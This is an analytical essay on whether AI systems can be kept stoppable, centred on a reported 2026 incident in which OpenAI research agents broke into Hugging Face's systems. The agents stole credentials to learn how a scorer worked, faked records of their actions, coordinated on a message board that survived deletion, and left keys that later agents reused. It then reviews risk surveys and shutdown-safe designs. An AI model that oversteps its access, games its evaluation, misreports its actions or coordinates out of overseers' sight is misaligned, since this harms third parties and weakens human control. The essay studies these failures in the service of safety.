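Fortune (2026) reported in July, before the investigations came out, that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task. It quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

The transcripts contradict the first of these claims. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues checked a sample of transcripts and found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. One agent called the attack malicious and did not take part. Another refused to use its power to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, though it kept its stolen access. Some considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset but decided against it on ethical grounds. So most of the agents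 recognised a limit and carried on, while a few respected one.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. He is very likely right, since OpenAI had nothing to gain from the attack. But agents planned the attack because they expected it to help them pass, so it was not simply an accident.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their exercises, but the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think most wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI model sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classed information about the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or transcripts of earlier attempts for about 30. The investigators' account is more convincing, because many agents already believed that their exercise had no solution, and they could already produce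 the flags.

All of this depends on reading the agents' chains of thought, which may not be honest. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in faking the record of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small trials. But they wrote about these plans openly in their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer wouldn't look there. This makes the reasoning more believable than a statement written for an audience, though it might become less believable if future models learn that people read it.

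The investigators were also cautious because they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read far more text than three people could. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

### How a careful company came to build them

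OpenAI reviewed its training runs and found that it had been rewarding this kind of behaviour. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the website had no setting for that. The agent took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time from there and was also rewarded.

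OpenAI's review found that such probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents both became more common over the course of a training run that fed into the research model. OpenAI had asked only for an agent that finishes its tasks, but some of the tasks were broken in ways that made them impossible to finish without breaking through barriers.

This is a case of someone building a useful system that turns out to be hard to stop. The builders worked at one of the best-funded AI companies in the world, rather than being hobbyists or fanatics. They had security staff on call and were running a safety test. LeCun's advice not to build a system once you realise it is unsafe works only if you realise in time. At OpenAI, one team saw the message board in May and another saw it in June, but the people who could have connected the two sightings didn't hear about it until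 later.

OpenAI replies that its customers would have been protected. When it reran the test with the instructions and software its products use, the model's tendency to attack outside systems fell more than 100-fold. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran these tests itself, after it knew what to look for, so the true figures could be worse. They still suggest that effective safeguards existed and that OpenAI had not applied them to its research.

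But a developer can't apply every safeguard everywhere, because it has to test a model with some of them off to find out what the model can do. It usually does this when the model is new and poorly understood, so a company's most capable system is likely to have the fewest restrictions when its builders know least about it.

### No attempt to survive

Hyperdimensional points out that the agents did not copy their own parameters to other computers, look for new hardware to run on or take other steps to avoid shutdown. OpenAI's hour-by-hour timeline records no such steps either. The models stayed on OpenAI's machines throughout, so as a last resort someone could have unplugged the computers they were running on.

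Some agents put themselves at risk instead of protecting themselves. The group wanted to run experiments likely to crash an agent or make it fail its task, so it recruited volunteers who had little time left. One agent received permission to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another still had plenty of working time but thought it had already ruined its chance of passing, so it decided that sacrificing itself was rational. A third promised to take part, tried to put it off for two hours, and seems to have given in after another agent told it that the result would save hundreds.

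These agents placed some value on continuing to run while they could still pass, and very little after that, which is roughly how LeCun said the coffee machine would behave. This is evidence against a general drive to survive, at least in these two models.

The incident is weak evidence about shutdown resistance because nobody told the agents that they were about to be switched off. Those that stopped on 12 July seem to have had no warning. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, some of the remaining agents decided to wait and one told the others that the route no longer worked, but losing access to a website is much milder than being shut down.

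The attack also outlasted the agents that began it. The agent that founded the message board passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same exercise and more time left. When OpenAI wiped the first board, agents built another within three days. The model behind them had been in training while the first board existed, so it retained what it had learned from using the messages after they were deleted. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code from the earlier attack and used them to take control of the software store again. Stopping every agent in a group may not end an attack if later agents can find what the group left behind.

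It is hard to tell from this how a more capable system would behave. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when their task was harder and when they had more room to reason. A better model would solve more exercises honestly and so have less reason to cheat. But no model can honestly solve an impossible exercise, and customers want agents that keep working for longer. A better model would probably also be better at hiding what it did. The faked records that Wijk and colleagues found in July were easy to spot, and they can't rule out having missed subtler ones.

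The incident does not show what the agents would have done if leaving OpenAI's machines had helped them to pass. METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse and trace the behaviour back to particular training runs. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months. The agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions from the August investigation. One of its three investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

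### How often somebody stops a harmful system

The Hugging Face attack received so much attention that it may give a false picture of how AI systems usually cause harm. For *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, collected about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. He had two language models from different companies classify each incident independently, under rules he had fixed in advance, and kept 1,213 for the analysis. In roughly 80% of these, nobody stopped the system.

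Where somebody could have stopped the system and didn't, the models also recorded what was missing:

- When the harm was informational, economic or societal, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional. A machine could be switched off, but nobody had the authority to order it.
- When the harm was physical, or the system was an agent, the missing element was mostly technical. People had no working means of halting it.

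The technical result matters most here because this question is mainly about agents that act in the world. It suggests that giving officials the power to order a shutdown would not be enough for such agents.

The 80% figure describes known incidents, not the chance that a stop will fail, because a collection of harms leaves out the cases in which somebody stopped a system before it did any harm. Suppose 5,000 systems misbehave, people stop 4,000 of them in time, and the other 1,000 cause harm. If nobody stops 800 of those 1,000, the failure rate is 80% in the collection but 16% across all 5,000 systems. The collection could also understate the failure rate, since some harms never come to light.

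Classifying with language models adds other problems. Fixed rules and two separate models guard against a careless reading by one model, but both could make the same mistake, since models from different companies have learned from much of the same text. It is fairly simple to determine whether a system was stopped if the report mentions it. Judging whether somebody could have stopped it, and what they lacked, is harder because it concerns something that never happened, and a short news report may not contain enough information to decide. Wijk and colleagues had trouble with their AI assistants, which is a reason to treat the split between legal and technical causes as a rough guide.

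Perez also argues that stopping a system depends on people and institutions as much as on a switch, citing an example from outside AI. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button beside them, but nobody did until a transit employee arrived. The man died ten days later.

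A company can also stop an AI system quickly when it alone controls the system and has a clear order to obey. On 12 June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, citing national security. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not fully restore them until 1 July.

Nobody gave such an order during the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its own machines, but it couldn't switch them off and didn't know whom to ask to do it. OpenAI had the authority and the means to switch them off, but throughout the attack it didn't know that it needed to.

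## What experts and forecasters believe

Five years before the Hugging Face attack, Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step from building capable planners to permanently losing control of them. The last step is existential catastrophe, which would destroy most of what humanity's future could have been worth. In 2023, superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave their own estimates. Each probability assumes all the earlier steps have happened, and each running total is the product of the probabilities up to that step.

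| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Running total | Superforecasters | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build capable, strategically aware planners | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and release them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
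| Some released systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's total is therefore about 5%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

He gave a 20% chance that incentives would be weak, mostly because planning might turn out to be less useful than it seems. He was less sure that safe versions would be much harder to build, because he thought that penalising visible power-seeking during training might help a lot and that developers would have reasons to be wary of a system they doubted.

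Carlsmith's estimates imply a 14% chance that developers will release systems that seek power against the developers' wishes and do enormous damage. This figure is more useful here than the 5% because it includes cases where people later regain control, and even in those cases someone would have built the kind of system that LeCun said people just don't build.

Carlsmith asked readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. His overall estimate was about 1% with low guesses for the steps and about 40% with high ones, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. Small differences at each step compound quickly, so someone who answered 80%, 90%, 60%, 80%, 60% and 95% would get an overall estimate of about 20%, despite differing from him by at most 20 percentage points on any step.

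He also noted that most of his friends and colleagues already worried about AI. His total leaves out catastrophes that skip a step, such as one in which someone releases a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. This omission matters because hobbyists and true believers may not need a commercial reason to act.

### Where his reviewers disagreed

Twelve people reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Nate Soares, who worked on one of the early power-seeking models, put the overall chance of catastrophe above 77%. Thorstad put it at 0.00002%, or one in five million.

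They disagreed much less about incentives. Eleven gave a separate figure for that step, with a median of 80%, the same as Carlsmith's. Only Thorstad's figure was below 50%, at 20%.

They disagreed far more about how hard it would be to build safe versions, with answers from 0.1% to 80%. Ben Garfinkel, who gave 15%, thought it might be easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power. The philosopher David Wallace gave 30%. He suspected that nobody will learn to build such capable systems without also learning a good deal about what motivates them. If he is right, much of the safety work is part of the engineering, and making the systems safe takes little extra effort.

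They also disagreed widely about whether people could recover from a trillion-dollar failure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, put the chance that humanity would permanently lose power after such a failure at 95%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*, put it at 20%. He expected correction to be fairly easy unless AI improved very suddenly or many systems kept up a deception together, because people would have control over computing power, better cybersecurity and help from other AI systems. Soares expected people to respond so badly to warnings that they could fail even if the technical problem were not very hard.

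The superforecasters' numbers follow a similar pattern. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 for the superforecasters' review and some related forecasts. Twenty-one superforecasters each worked alone in September 2022, and then a larger group compared views and updated their forecasts until May 2023.

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about developers, giving a 42% chance of a world where developers have strong incentives to build these systems and safe ones are much harder to make, twice his 21%. Their chance of a trillion-dollar failure was close to his, at 10% against 14%. They differed most on whether such a failure would grow into a permanent loss of human power, which they gave a 5% chance and he gave 40%. Their low total therefore mostly reflects confidence that people would regain control of a dangerous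 system, and doesn't support the view that nobody would build one.

The Hugging Face attack is slightly relevant here. People contained it, though slowly, and a trillion-dollar failure would presumably involve systems that are better at avoiding detection.

When the superforecasters estimated the chance of catastrophe directly, they said 1%, five times what their separate answers imply. This may be because people find it hard to imagine that several unlikely things have already happened when they judge the next one. The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would count as a catastrophe, but that is largely a moral judgement, which a forecasting record can't support.

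In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith (2023) says the review made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view but did not change it much. He had not found the written arguments very persuasive, and he was unsure how much to trust forecasters on questions about events decades away, where their record is less proven. These reasons are fair, but they could also be used to dismiss any unwelcome forecast. He concedes that higher numbers from the forecasters would have made him more confident, so lower ones should make him somewhat less confident.

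The same gap appeared in a separate project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while AI experts gave 12%. The organisers hoped that debate would bring the two groups' estimates closer, but one participant complained in a comment under Carlsmith's post that their subgroup hardly debated at all.

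### A tool or an agent

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts about the off switch itself. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including these:

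| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
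| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that people who thought they could always turn an AI off also tended to think that it would be a tool without goals and that others overstated the risks. He calls this seeing AI as a controllable tool. People with the opposing view, who see AI as an uncontrollable agent, expect it to have a drive to preserve itself and are concerned about catastrophe. Views also varied with whether and when people wanted AI that surpasses the best human scientists. Those who wanted it built soon averaged 3.4 on the off-switch statement, and those who never wanted it built averaged 1.8.

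These are tendencies more than separate camps, because Field counted beliefs as linked at correlations as low as 0.25. Despite what his labels suggest, safety researchers and people in industry gave similar answers on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, but very different ones on whether people can always turn the systems off. An engineer can expect a system to resist shutdown and still think people will be able to turn it off.

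Many of the experts didn't know the main argument on the other side, instrumental convergence. Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but in his results 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Experts who knew safety concepts were less likely to agree that people can always turn AI off. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed, against 41% of the rest.

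Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but his own experiment gives this little support. He randomly assigned people to read either one of three warnings about advanced technology (by Russell, Aschenbrenner and the computer scientist Bill Joy) or a Wired article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the readings clearly changed anyone's mind, though a reading of under five minutes is a weak test. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, which would account for about 5% of the variation in answers. Even that correlation may arise because people who are already worried are more likely to learn the vocabulary.

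The sample is small and partly drawn from Field's own circle. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of whom came through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, and just 87 people reached the survey's final third. The words "always" and "just" also make the off-switch statement easy to reject. The responses don't distinguish people who expect systems to resist from people who doubt that anyone could reach every copy or would want to use the switch.

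### How the audience and the wording change the answer

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has run them since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

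The median answer rose to 10% on a narrower version of the question, which covered only cases where people could not control the AI. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so mentioning loss of control probably brought a particular story to mind and made the outcome seem more likely.

In the next round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median on the broad question was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and analyzed responses from 1,580. It says researchers at frontier developers are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences that supplied the names. These researchers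 include many of the people whose decisions matter most here.

The choice of audience can move the median much further than a change of wording:

| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2023 | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same | 10% |
| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
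| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | About 50% |

The Harvard figure comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which attributes the gap partly to self-selection, since people who fear AI are more likely to attend an evening event about it. The organisers collected the answers before the event began, so the speakers could not have influenced them.

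Similar probabilities can refer to very different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts in a survey by the MIT AI Risk Initiative saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds safeguards. The survey defined catastrophic harm as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. A large financial crash caused by trading software could meet that definition even if nobody lost control of an AI for more than a few hours.

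Surveys like these are useful for finding where people disagree. Carlsmith's reviewers mostly agreed that developers would have incentives to build these systems, but disagreed about how hard it would be to make them safe and how likely recovery would be. An average of guesses about an unprecedented event does not measure how likely it is. Trying an off switch on a running system is a better test of the switch than a survey.

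The public is more pessimistic than most experts. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, so fear of losing control evidently doesn't stop people from using them.

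Support for rules comes closer than that fear to showing how much people trust companies to keep their systems stoppable. NDTV cites an AI Policy Institute survey in which 83% of Americans wanted to regulate AI or slow its development, though that figure combines people who want a reporting rule with people who want a halt. In the same survey, 65% wanted American companies to pace their work even without an agreement with China.

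### Insiders who expect trouble

Some people who have worked on these systems are among the most worried. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, then said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

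Palisade, which ran the shutdown tests on maths problems, has published interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Nanda of DeepMind says it is at least 10%, and calls that absurdly high.

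These interviews can't show what most staff think, because Palisade found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams are overrepresented. But they show that someone can believe the work might kill everyone and still keep doing it. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the danger. That is a sensible reason for a safety researcher to stay, though a company can benefit from employing such people whether or not it follows their advice.

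Irving is more critical of the companies. He thinks they could stop on their own, and that they exaggerate how much the danger is purely a coordination problem.

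## Designs meant to keep capable systems stoppable

A company that continues developing AI, though Irving thinks it could stop, can still try to build systems that people can switch off. It could deny an agent the means to resist, but Thornley has argued that this is difficult and would make the agent less useful, because web browsers, text channels and an understanding of the world help an agent resist but also make it useful. Much of the theoretical work is therefore on finding goals that give an agent no reason to resist.

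### Paying the machine for lost time

The coffee machine has a reason to interfere with its off switch whenever it values finishing the job and being off differently. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examined a way of making the two values equal, called utility indifference, which co-author Stuart Armstrong had devised.

The machine has one score for its work, *N*, and another for shutting down properly, *S*. If nobody presses the button, it receives *N*. If somebody does, it receives *S* plus a correction:

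correction = (expected *N* if nobody presses) − (expected *S* if somebody presses)

Suppose the machine expects its work to be worth 10 and shutting down to be worth 0. The correction is then 10, so it expects 10 either way. If luck raises the value of its work to 1,000, the correction rises to 1,000 too. Soares and colleagues proved that this machine shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it would not give up anything, however small, to change the chance of a press.

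The same proof reveals a serious flaw. A machine that accepts its own shutdown may build other machines that don't. In one example, the machine runs a construction project and writes the software that controls the heavy machinery. Suppose, using invented numbers, that software which obeys a stop command takes slightly longer to write, so the work scores 9.99 instead of 10. Without the stop command, the machinery would keep going after a shutdown, which scores −1,000 on *S*. The machine leaves the command out anyway. If somebody presses the button, it receives −1,000 plus a correction of 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, for a total of 10. With the stop command, it would have received 9.99. The correction cancels the penalty that *S* should have imposed for the damage, so the machine still scores higher by leaving the command out.

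A stranger failure arises because this machine plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a coin toss decides whether its work is worth 10 or 0. If the machine only watches the coin, the expected value is 5. It could also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value of its work, given no press, is 10. The correction also gives it 10 when the button is pressed, so it builds the arm. In a more realistic setting, such a machine might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever they failed. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing damage after a bad result so that people would press the button for it.

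Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. They were less hopeful about solving the construction machinery problem, because the whole method depends on compensation. They also rejected LeCun's simpler proposal to add penalties, since the machine would still have a reason to look for tricks the penalties missed. They compared the penalties to a cooling element added to a toaster to counteract a heating coil that burns the bread.

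The machine existed only in a model with three time steps, so nobody knows what a developer would lose by building it. The proof does imply one drawback, because a machine that plans as if it will never be switched off has no reason to save its work in case it is.

### Agents that don't care how long they run

The theorems about shutdown buttons assume that, given any two prospects, an agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. Thornley (2025) drops that assumption in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. His agents have preferences only between runs of the same length.

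Suppose an economist asks such an agent to analyse some data. If it stops early, it can hand in an analysis that scores 5 or one that scores 3. If it stops late, it can hand in one that scores 9 or one that scores 7. The agent picks 5 over 3 and 9 over 7. It has no preference between the early 5 and the late 9, which in Thornley's sense means that it picks between them at random. It would still pick at random if the late analysis scored 900.

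In most real decisions, an agent can't choose outright how long it will run, because it might be shut down early or late whatever it does. For these cases Thornley proves, under some further conditions, that the agent will follow a rule he calls Neutrality. It will not accept worse results for every possible running time in order to change the odds of each. For example, an agent summarising a legal case might have a 65% chance of an early shutdown, when its summary would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, when it would score 9. Under Neutrality, it would not spend time on a script that changed those chances to 25% and 75% but lowered the scores to 1 and 7.

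- Without the script, the expected score is 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 9 = 5.1.
- With the script, it is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.5.

An agent that maximises its expected score writes the script, but a neutral agent doesn't, because 3 is better than 1 and 9 is better than 7.

This rule is attractive because it doesn't depend on the agent having good goals. An agent whose only goal was to make paperclips would still make as many as it could in the time it had, but it would not give up any paperclips to get more time. Thornley calls the design a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to make agents that do what people want and to make them reliably averse to resisting shutdown. He expects it to be easier to instil than either. The length of a run is easy to measure, while judging whether an agent has manipulated somebody requires a subtle understanding of what people want.

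One objection is that other people could exploit an agent with gaps in its preferences. Suppose someone prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint. He might swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up worse off. A capable agent might notice this danger and fill in its gaps, which would bring back a preference about shutdown. Thornley replies that the agent could instead make a plan and stick to it, such as never taking plain mint after giving up mint with chips. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but that doesn't matter to Thornley as long as developers can train agents to do it.

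### Training a neutral agent

To produce such agents, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, have an agent attempt the same task many times without remembering its earlier attempts, and reward it less for choosing the same length again and again:

reward = *λ*^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *c* is the agent's score and *m* is the best score available at the length it chose, so a long run earns no extra reward just because higher scores are possible in it. *i* is the number of the attempt, *k* is the number of available lengths, and *a* is how many times the agent has already chosen this length. *λ* is a number below 1, such as 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long run in all of its first four attempts. On the fifth, it gets 0.9² = 0.81 of the normal reward for another long run and 0.9⁻², or about 1.23 times the normal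 reward, for a short one. The agent can't alternate between lengths, because it doesn't remember its earlier choices. Its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then score as well as it can at that length.

This works in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. On grids they had never seen, conventionally trained agents always chose the same run length in a given grid. The new agents varied theirs, scoring about 0.75 on a scale from 0 (always one length) to 1 (an even split). They also collected about 74% of the coin value available at their chosen length, compared with 64% to 67% for the conventional agents. Cullen and colleagues think the randomness kept the new agents from learning the training grids too closely.

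Language models are a harder test. The April 2026 results looked almost perfect, but the team later found that the order of the answer options had produced part of the effect, and reran everything with larger models. The October version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* covers four open-weight models. They learned to vary the length and almost always chose the better piece of work. The team then gave them problems like the legal summary, which differ from the training problems because the model can only change the odds of a late shutdown. This is how often each model gave up quality to do so:

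| Model | Ordinary training | New training | Ordinary training, small gain | New training, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

In the "small gain" columns, interfering raises the model's expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. The new training reduced interference everywhere. When there was little to gain, two models interfered slightly less than half the time, which making their answers more random would not have achieved. But on the main test, every model still gave something up to postpone its shutdown about two-thirds of the time or more, a failure rate too high for a safety mechanism. The models were also answering multiple-choice questions about imaginary shutdowns, and an agent halfway through a real job might do better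 or worse.

Neutrality has some of the same trouble with successors as utility indifference. In a reply under the October version, someone who is apparently on the team concedes that these preferences alone don't guarantee anything about other agents that a neutral agent creates. A neutral agent would create helpers if doing so improved the results at every length. The reply adds that the easiest helper to make is an exact copy, which would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent would not give up anything to hide what it was doing. This is reassuring about copies, but less so about an agent that hires a different company's model because it is cheaper.

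### A machine that wants to be off

A developer could make shutdown an agent's goal instead of making the agent indifferent to it. In 2016, Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter described an agent that heads for a state it can never leave. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls this agent "suicidal" because it shuts down immediately if it can, which makes it easy to stop but means it does no work.

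In *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose a way to get work out of an AI whose goal is to be shut down. People keep control of the shutdown button and press it in return for a finished job. Conitzer develops the idea in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026). The system's main goal is to be shut down, and its second goal, if it can't manage that, is to be helpful. It runs inside a deliberately weak enclosure, which sits inside another that is as strong as possible. A shutdown button lies just outside the inner enclosure. Any ability that would worry the developer should be enough for the system to escape the inner enclosure and reach the button.

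For example, a developer worried that a system might gain free access to the internet can set up a public website and tell the system that a single visit will switch it off. A system that gains access would then rather visit that site than do anything else online. If the developer worries that the system might manipulate people, the developer can give it puzzles about what other people are thinking and make the solution open the inner enclosure. The puzzles have to be easier than manipulating a real person. The system is trying to set off these alarms, whereas most alarms have to work on a system that may be trying to avoid them.

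Conitzer lists many ways the design could go wrong. The system might do something terrible to get itself shut down, or first build other systems to make sure it stays off. It might put off its shutdown because its training also taught it to finish every task, much as some models in Palisade's tests kept doing maths. People might come to depend on a system that worked well for years and then reached the button. The design has not been tested in an experiment, and it relies on the developer to guess every dangerous ability in advance.

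The design is also hard for a developer to accept, because the product switches itself off just as it becomes most capable. Conitzer worries that after each shutdown the company would strengthen the inner enclosure a little and turn the system back on, until the valve no longer opened at any pressure. That decision would be easier if a rival's system had no valve.

### Prediction without action

Yoshua Bengio, who worried in the 2019 thread about the one person reckless enough to release a dangerous system, has since proposed building AI without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper he wrote with colleagues, describes a design called Scientist AI. One part of it produces possible explanations for what people have observed, and another weighs those explanations to answer questions and reports how uncertain it is. The system is supposed to say what is probably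 true without trying to bring anything about. If it has no outcome to protect, it has no reason to resist being switched off. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it, with about $30 million in donations.

This design revives Karnofsky's idea of a tool and has the same weakness, since a programmer could make the predictor part of an agent by having a computer act on its answers. Its safety therefore depends on its owners as well as on how it was built.

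Bengio's team also proposes using the predictor to screen the actions of AI agents, which could work even if customers insist on having agents. Before an agent acts, the predictor estimates the chance that the action will cause serious harm, and blocks it if the chance is too high. But it may also block harmless actions. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the predictor wrongly blocks 1% of them, the agent is blocked needlessly 100 times a day. Its owner will then want a more permissive setting, which also lets more harmful actions through. The 2025 paper sets out a research plan and reports no working system, so it can't show how often a real predictor would be wrong.

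### Rules written for the models

Frontier developers have mostly chosen something much simpler. They write down how their models should behave and train them to do it.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and priorities the company wants its Claude models to have. For the present stage of AI development, it ranks not undermining human oversight above the model's other values, including its ethics. Claude may disagree, and may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it may not lie, sabotage work or copy itself elsewhere to avoid correction, retraining or shutdown.

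The constitution also says that this priority should not depend on the model's doubts about its own judgement. That addresses the weakness in the off-switch game, where a machine defers to people only while it is unsure what they want. Claude is supposed to accept correction even when it is confident that the people are wrong, though training may not be able to produce that behaviour.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, instead bar models from adopting goals beyond their instructions, including self-preservation, evading shutdown, and collecting credentials or computing power. An agent on a long job should work within an agreed scope, which must include a time or condition for stopping. The ban covers goals that a model pursues for their own sake. OpenAI's agents collected credentials in July to pass a test, so it was the scope rule that should have stopped them.

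The evidence on obedience is good for situations developers have anticipated, such as a clear instruction to allow shutdown. It is worse for unfamiliar situations and for models that are not part of a product, such as the research model behind most of the July attack.

Even a well-behaved model may refuse to shut down another model. The constitution allows conscientious objection, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which predates the published text, mostly objected openly to doing so. Anyone who relies on one AI system to switch off another therefore needs a second way to do it.

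These rules are popular with developers because they require little extra training. Much of the training that teaches a model to accept correction also makes it follow instructions, which customers pay for anyway.

### Brakes outside the model

A developer can also assume that the agent may misbehave, and prepare the people and equipment around it to stop it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI adopted a procedure under which its responders pause suspicious activity unless they can identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. Previously, a run continued unless somebody decided to stop it.

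On 19 July, staff following this procedure would have begun stopping the runs about five hours sooner. Its effect on 27 June is less clear, because staff judged a genuine alert to be unimportant. If "false alarm" includes real but minor alerts, the procedure might have changed nothing that day.

The procedure also can't help when the monitoring raises no alert, as happened during the Hugging Face attack. Each pause interrupts expensive work, so if responders often run out of time on harmless alerts, the company will be tempted to make its monitoring less sensitive, and nobody outside the company would notice.

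Limits on credentials and computing can make stopping the default in a more mechanical way. A train driver has to keep pressure on a handle, and if he collapses, the train brakes by itself. Similarly, an agent whose passwords expire every hour stops unless somebody renews them, and an agent with a fixed budget of computing time stops when the budget runs out. The keys that agents found after the Hugging Face attack would have been useless to them once expired. But long jobs also stop if the person who should renew the permission is asleep, and a company that automates the renewal removes the safeguard.

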